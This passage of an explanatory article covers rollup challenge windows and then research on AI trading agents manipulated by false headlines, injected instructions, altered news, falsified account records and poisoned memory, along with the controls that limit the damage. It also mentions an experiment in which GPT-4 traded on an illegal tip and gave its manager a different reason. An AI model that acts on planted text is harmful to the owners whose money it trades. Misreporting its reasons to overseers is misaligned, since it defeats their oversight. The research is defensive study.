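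Sky delays new rules, but Chronicle can freeze a price immediately, and voters can switch off certain functions without the usual delay. At Moonwell, a power to suspend liquidations at once could have saved most of the borrowers' money, and a mistaken stop is usually easier to reverse than a forced sale. But suspending liquidations during a real crash leaves lenders exposed, and MakerDAO's own documentation warns that authorised people could cut off a price feed by mistake or out of malice.

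### Seven days to prove a claim false

Some blockchains delay every withdrawal. A rollup is a separate, cheaper blockchain that processes transactions and regularly reports the results to Ethereum, where users' deposits stay. Ethereum's guide *Optimistic Rollups* explains that these rollups treat each report as correct unless somebody proves otherwise during a challenge window. Users have generally had to wait about seven days for the window to close before moving money back to Ethereum. Arbitrum One and Base, the two largest rollups, held just over $16 billion and $12.12 billion respectively when The Defiant published *Base Announces Azul Upgrade*.

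Proving a report false takes less than a day. Most of the week is a precaution against an attack in which a majority of the computers that run Ethereum refuse to record the proof. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, by an organisation that rates rollups, divides the time as follows:

- one day to notice the attack
- five days to agree on and install new software that excludes the attackers
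- one day to complete the challenge

Five days may be too short. One reader replied that Ethereum had needed nearly a month to settle its response to the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund.

L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* later reduced the minimum to five days for rollups whose security council can still step in. It allows one day to outbid anyone paying to keep the proof off Ethereum, and four days for network failures. Four days is eight times the 12 hours that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had suggested as an upper limit, based on the worst disruption so far. Arbitrum's window had already shrunk by accident from seven days to six days and eight hours, because it was counted in blocks and they came every 12 seconds instead of the assumed 13.

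Users who cannot wait pay a middleman, who gives them the money at once and collects it when the window closes. A middleman with $10 million can advance about $1.4 million a day if each sum is locked up for seven days, and $2 million a day if it is locked up for five. In *Faster Withdrawals*, Base gives this as its reason for shortening its own window to five days, and says it expects lower fees.

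Anyone may act as a watcher, and one honest watcher is enough. Without one, a false report becomes final and whoever submitted it can withdraw other people's money. Base's *Proof System* points out that the same can happen if watchers cannot afford to dispute every false claim, so Base runs its own watcher as a backstop.

Base now also accepts two kinds of proof for each report, one from sealed hardware and one purely mathematical. If both support the same result, the wait falls by several days to one day, because the two methods are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

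A challenge tests only whether the rollup followed its rules. If an oracle on a rollup reported DAI at $1.30 and a lending program liquidated a loan at that price, the calculation would be correct. Nobody could use a challenge to prove the report false, and the borrower's loss would become final when the challenge window closed.

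## AI trading agents that act on false headlines

An AI trading agent is a program in which a language model reads prices and news and then places or proposes trades. A lending program on a blockchain acts on a number from a price feed, but a trading agent also acts on text, so anyone who can publish a believable report can try to influence it. Some agents consist of one model answering one question. Others copy an investment firm, with separate instances of a model acting as the analysts, the trader and the risk manager.

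American brokers opened ordinary customers' accounts to AI trading agents during 2026. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Its customers can connect an agent made by another company, and since July they have been able to let it trade options as well as shares. A later paper, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), reports that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have followed.

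The first paper compares 15 agent designs from academic research. Fourteen of them read news. None both recorded where a news item came from and required a second source before trading on it, and none could stop trading without waiting for the model to answer. Seven of the teams had released their code, and none of it enforced a loss limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, and brokers' own products may have better protection, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

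### What three models did with a false headline

Wang and Saxena gave each of three models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) 108 market descriptions and asked every question three times. Each description included the name of a real company, its recent share price and the model's holding of 300 shares. The model had to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions also included an invented, unsourced report that the authorities were investigating the company.

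DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. The models nearly always sold the whole holding. They differed much more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold if the price had just dropped 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if the holding was losing money.

The researchers then replayed four real hoaxes, each with the source it first appeared under. They were the fake Emulex press release of 2000, the 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, the false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, and a 2022 tweet from an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly.

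| Share of decisions to sell | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented report of an investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, without Obama's name | Almost none | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Almost none | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held in 318 of its 324 decisions on the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and in 307 of those 318 it said that the claim needed confirmation. An owner would want this caution, but Luna did not extend it to company news and sold on the Emulex release every time.

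Testing a model on famous hoaxes can be misleading, as Gemini's responses to the Associated Press tweet show. When the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. It had apparently memorized the event but not learned to doubt similar claims. A forger will write something new, so a model's results on old hoaxes are a poor guide to how it will respond.

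### One headline and 400 agents

One customer who sells 300 shares on a false report loses some money. To find out what happens when many agents do it together, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market in a single share that is always worth $100. The price moves every second:

price change = impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + a little random noise

The price impact starts at $0.0004 a share and can grow fivefold when prices become volatile, because real traders withdraw their offers then. Value traders, who know the share is worth $100, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides with the probabilities measured for one of the three models. The agents decide at staggered times, each once every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents, the most popular of the 15 designs, takes to reach a decision. The false report of an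 investigation reaches 14 of every 15 agents.

Without agents, the report lowered the price by 0.1%. When the market included 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by at least 5% in only 2% of runs. Falls that large happened in 30% of runs once there were 150 agents, and in 92% once there were 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model they used. With 400 agents, the deepest fall averaged about 9.6%.

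The volume of selling accounts for most of that fall. If 14 in 15 of the 400 agents each sell 300 shares within four minutes, about 467 shares reach the market every second. The value traders buy at that rate only when the price is about $5.80 too low. The orders also arrive in random clumps, which move the price more in a volatile market, so the price briefly falls several dollars further.

In one typical run the price stayed at $100 until the orders arrived four minutes after the headline, then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The agents in such runs sold 63% of their owners' shares at least 5% below their value, and the owners ended 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares. A forger who had sold the share short beforehand would profit, as Mark Jakob did with Emulex. The White House took 24 minutes to deny the tariff headline of 2025, and a crash like this one would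 be over by then.

Agents can also deepen a fall that was not caused by a false headline. In a second test, a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, about as far as the market fell on 6 May 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell by 17.3%, because DeepSeek tends to sell when it is losing money. Luna agents, which ignore price changes, made no difference.

### Why the exchange's pause never started

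Wang and Saxena added the American price bands for large companies to their market. The bands sit 5% either side of the five-minute average price, and they did not trigger a pause in any of 300 headline runs, 100 with each model.

The selling lasted about four minutes, nearly as long as the period the average covers, so the band moved down with the price. If a share trades at $100 for three minutes and then at around $94 for two, the five-minute average falls to $97.60 and the lower edge of the band drops from $95 to about $92.70. The band probably reduced the fall, which averaged 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents under the rule, but the price never stayed at the edge for long enough.

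The rule did trigger about two pauses in each run of the larger crash. They limited the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without the rule and 9.2% without the agents.

### Freezes, limits and second sources

The researchers then tested controls that a broker or an agent's owner could add. All of them are ordinary program rules that run outside the language model.

- **Order freeze.** If the price falls unusually fast within a minute, the program blocks the agent's new orders for ten minutes.
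- **Loss limit.** An agent that has lost 3% of a full position may not trade any more. The program uses the broker's prices, so a false report cannot alter the calculation. A separate cap prevents the agent from holding more than 300 shares.
- **Corroboration.** The agent may act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents that behave like DeepSeek.

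| Control | False headline | Moderate selling by others | Crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Corroboration stops agents from acting on the false headline, provided that the second source is independent. It does not stop them from reacting to falling prices, which they can see for themselves. When the check wrongly passed the false report for a random half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. When it failed for a quarter of 800, the market crashed in 80% to 100%. In both cases 200 agents acted on the false report, about as many as it took to crash the market without any check. Whether the market crashes therefore seems to depend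 mainly on the number of agents fooled, and a check that works for three quarters of them may not be enough. With the freeze and the loss limit also in place, the market did not crash in any run, even when half of the agents were fooled.

The loss limit worked less well against the headline, because agents sell on the news before they have lost anything, and 6% of runs still crashed. The limit has to stop the agent from trading. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss, which instead sells automatically, set at a 3% loss. The first sales pushed other agents past their own limits, which triggered more sales, and in 400 of 450 runs the price fell by more than half. The order freeze could not help, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. Even with the freeze on, the crash like that of 2010 became a collapse in all 150 runs.

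A stop-loss is sensible for one investor in a large market, but when hundreds of agents set one at the same price, they all try to sell at once and there are too few buyers.

### Faster agents and needless stops

Faster agents made the crash much worse in the simulation. When DeepSeek agents decided every four minutes, the crash grew from 9.2% to 17.3%. It reached 24.6% at two minutes and 35.9% at one minute. The value traders can buy only a limited number of shares per second, and faster agents keep selling as the price falls, before those buyers have absorbed the previous round of sales. With the freeze and the loss limit, the fall was again 9.2%, even at one minute.

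Ordinary trading can also trigger the freeze, which starts when the price drops by more than three standard deviations of its usual one-minute movement. In the simulation that is roughly 20 cents, and two agents selling 300 shares each at the same moment would move the price by 24 cents. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and 400 Gemini agents, which like to buy dips, 2.4 times. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations cut those figures to 0.2 and 1.5. The deepest fall then stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents, so the higher threshold seems better.

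Wang and Saxena also tested whether a freeze would trap owners in a share that should fall, by cutting the true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents drove the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners finished 4.2 to 5.9 points behind investors who had held on. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The owners still lost 8%, but they did not sell at the bottom.

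### How far to trust the simulation

The market has only one stock, and the agents are much simpler than the products people use. They use one model, have no memory or other investments, and each sells everything in a single order. The study varied 15 settings to see which affected the results. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, but 600 did so in 97%. When every agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did. In a smaller test, Luna made every agent's decisions live, and the market crashed just as often as with the measured probabilities.

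The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the assumed market depth, meaning how many shares the market can absorb. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes moves the simulated price by 2.6%, which Wang and Saxena compare to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time, which they note is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But all 1,500 would have to hold about $30,000 each of the same share. That is far-fetched for a large company, but easier to imagine for a small one that is popular with private investors.

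The assumption I would question first, if this were a forecast, is that the value traders always know what the share is worth.

Real traders often hesitate to buy after a correction, and United's shares stayed underpriced for about a week. If buyers in the simulation hesitated like that, the fall would be deeper and the rebound slower. But real traders might spot the fake sooner than the agents and start buying earlier. The simulation is good evidence about which controls work and in what order, but weak evidence about how likely a crash is on a given day.

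### False news and a single agent

The second paper, from October 2026, looks at one agent's decisions in much more detail. Wang and Saxena built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and had it trade 15 American shares. They wrote 62 false items, varying both the technique and the kind of event invented, and assumed the forger could only post in public. An item succeeded if adding it to the same data changed the agent's decision. Repeating the question 150 times without a false item never changed a decision.

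False news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time. Text that tried to give the agent new instructions, the attack most security tests look for, changed it 14% of the time. The agent's owner has told it to treat news as evidence, so it handles a lie about a company as ordinary input, while an order to abandon its task conflicts with what it is doing.

Two invented reports about company executives misled the agent every time, on all 15 shares. Removing the surface signs of credibility from such a report, while leaving the claim itself unchanged, cut the success rate to zero, so the agent was judging how the report looked. Those signs can't be used to filter out false reports, because genuine breaking news has them too, and an agent that stopped responding to them would miss real events.

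The agent's situation also mattered. A table of invented market indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to do nothing, and 12% when it had been about to buy. In a test with five shares, a cautious trading style cut success from 70% to 28%. Adding up to 240 other headlines alongside the false item did not help, but none of them contradicted it. A denial from a real newspaper might have done better, but nobody has tested that yet.

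Using a larger model helped only partly. On the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision 44% of the time and GPT-5 45%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o caught the items that contradicted market data it could see, but still fell for 93% of the invented facts. All of these models were old by October 2026, so newer ones may do better. But part of the problem is a lack of information, since a model that cannot check a claim can judge it only by how plausible it seems.

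Some tests also make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item that the researchers had marked as adversarial, but when the same items appeared unmarked among ordinary headlines, 46% of them changed its decision.

### Three analysts who agree

Adding more agents helped in some arrangements and not in others. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three kinds of team, on eight shares:

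| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to one reviewer, who advises the trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |

In the debate, the analysts talked one another into accepting the false story, so the trader saw three analysts who agreed, much like the outlets that repeated the tariff headline. The analysts who worked separately did better because the reviewer could compare the story with what the others had found in prices and company accounts. The false story still reached the trader's advisers in every run, but the trader received a hedged summary and did not act on it.

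The team with separate analysts might have scored well only because it traded less. It made about as many trades as the single agent when there was no false news, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because only one share in eight produced any trades.

Checking a headline's source can also fail. The four hoaxes in the first paper came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release distributor, so a program that checked only the source's label would probably have accepted all four. A digital signature shows who issued a statement, not whether it is true. If Emulex had signed its genuine releases, the missing signature would have exposed the forgery, but signatures would not have helped with the American energy secretary's mistaken tanker post. Requiring a signature would also make an agent ignore true stories that a newspaper breaks before the company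 has said anything.

Wang and Saxena therefore suggest tying the size of a trade to the strength of the evidence. An agent might sell a tenth of a holding on an unconfirmed report and wait for a second source before selling the rest. They have not yet tested this. In their trials, each false item led the agent to trade about $16,000, or 80% of what it could spend, so even a crude cap would have removed most of the exposure.

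### Smaller edits and false records

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests subtler changes to what an agent reads. Its program makes small misleading alterations to genuine financial news, keeps the versions that a detector is unlikely to flag, and learns from the trading agent's reactions which kinds of alteration work. On Bitcoin data, 69% of the items the agent retrieved were altered, and 26.67% of its decisions changed. The program also adjusted the agent's own instructions to encourage a bias such as overconfidence, which somebody who can only publish news could not do, so the 26.67% does not measure the effect of altered news alone. Giving the agent a structured summary of past prices made it steadier.

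A third kind of change is invisible to people, including an owner who reads the headlines to check on the agent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which researchers made such changes to one day's headlines. The trading system's annual return fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case.

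*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared two types of agent over one month of real prices for about 100 large American companies: a flexible agent that chose its own tools and a fixed agent that followed a set sequence of steps. Each started with $5,000, and the test ignored trading costs. The flexible agent gained 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news added. It also put up to 77% of its money into a single share. The fixed agent gained 5.83% with false news, which the paper calls close to its normal result, although another of its tables puts that result at 0.91%. One month of a rising market is too little to show that either type resists false news.

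False information about the agent's own account had a more striking effect. The fixed agent was told at every step that it still held shares it had already sold, so it kept selling, built up a large bet against a rising market and lost 61%. The flexible agent was told that it held none of a share it was buying, so it kept buying. It finished 9.83% up, better than when nobody had interfered, because the share happened to rise. A profit is therefore not evidence that an agent acted on true information, and a loss limit should use the broker's records rather than the agent's own reports.

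### When the correction does not reach the agent

An agent with a memory can keep acting on a false report after everyone else has dropped it. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. On the first day, an agent reads an altered headline about a company and stores the belief that the company's prospects are good. It buys shares on the third and fifth days, and a loss on the ninth day prompts a review. Even if the headline had been corrected within the hour, the agent would have kept the belief until somebody found and removed it.

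Finding the trades that depended on a false headline would be hard at present. Ren and colleagues looked for studies that record everything needed to reconstruct one decision, meaning the dated inputs, the reasoning, the reason for the order, the version of the model and any human approval, but found none. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4 traded on an illegal tip and usually gave its manager a different reason. An owner therefore needs a program that the agent cannot alter to record which trades depended on which headlines.

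### What regulators had said by late 2026

Regulators had issued more warnings about trading agents than rules for them. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown, according to Wang and Saxena's first paper. The same month, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chairman 13 questions about AI agents that make the same trades at the same time. Ren and colleagues collect the more formal texts.

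| Body | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA, which oversees American brokers | December 2025 | Warns of agents that exceed the user's authority; expects testing, monitoring and human oversight |
| ESMA, the EU's markets regulator | February 2026 | A firm stays fully responsible for trading algorithms that it gets from others |
| Federal Reserve and OCC, American bank supervisors | April 2026 | New guidance on models leaves AI agents outside its scope |
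| Bank of England | April 2026 | Plans simulations, with other countries, of agents that herd in a crisis |
| Prudential Regulation Authority, the British bank supervisor | Amended April 2026 | Model-risk principles cover any AI model that informs business decisions |
| OSFI, the Canadian bank supervisor | Takes effect May 2027 | Model-risk rules explicitly cover AI |

Older rules for automated trading are stricter. Since 2018 the EU has required investment firms that use trading algorithms to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. An American rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The SEC first enforced it against Knight Capital, whose software sent more than four million mistaken orders in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and lost over $460 million. The cause was old code reactivated on one server,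 not false news, and nothing outside the trading program stopped the orders.

Those rules would catch another failure like Knight Capital's, but they are less suited to false headlines. An order to sell 300 shares is small and ordinary, as are the 399 others that arrive in the same four minutes, so a limit on each customer's orders would let all of them through. The order freeze that worked in the simulation responds to the price. None of the texts that Ren and colleagues list requires such a freeze, or requires an agent to find a second source before it trades on the news.
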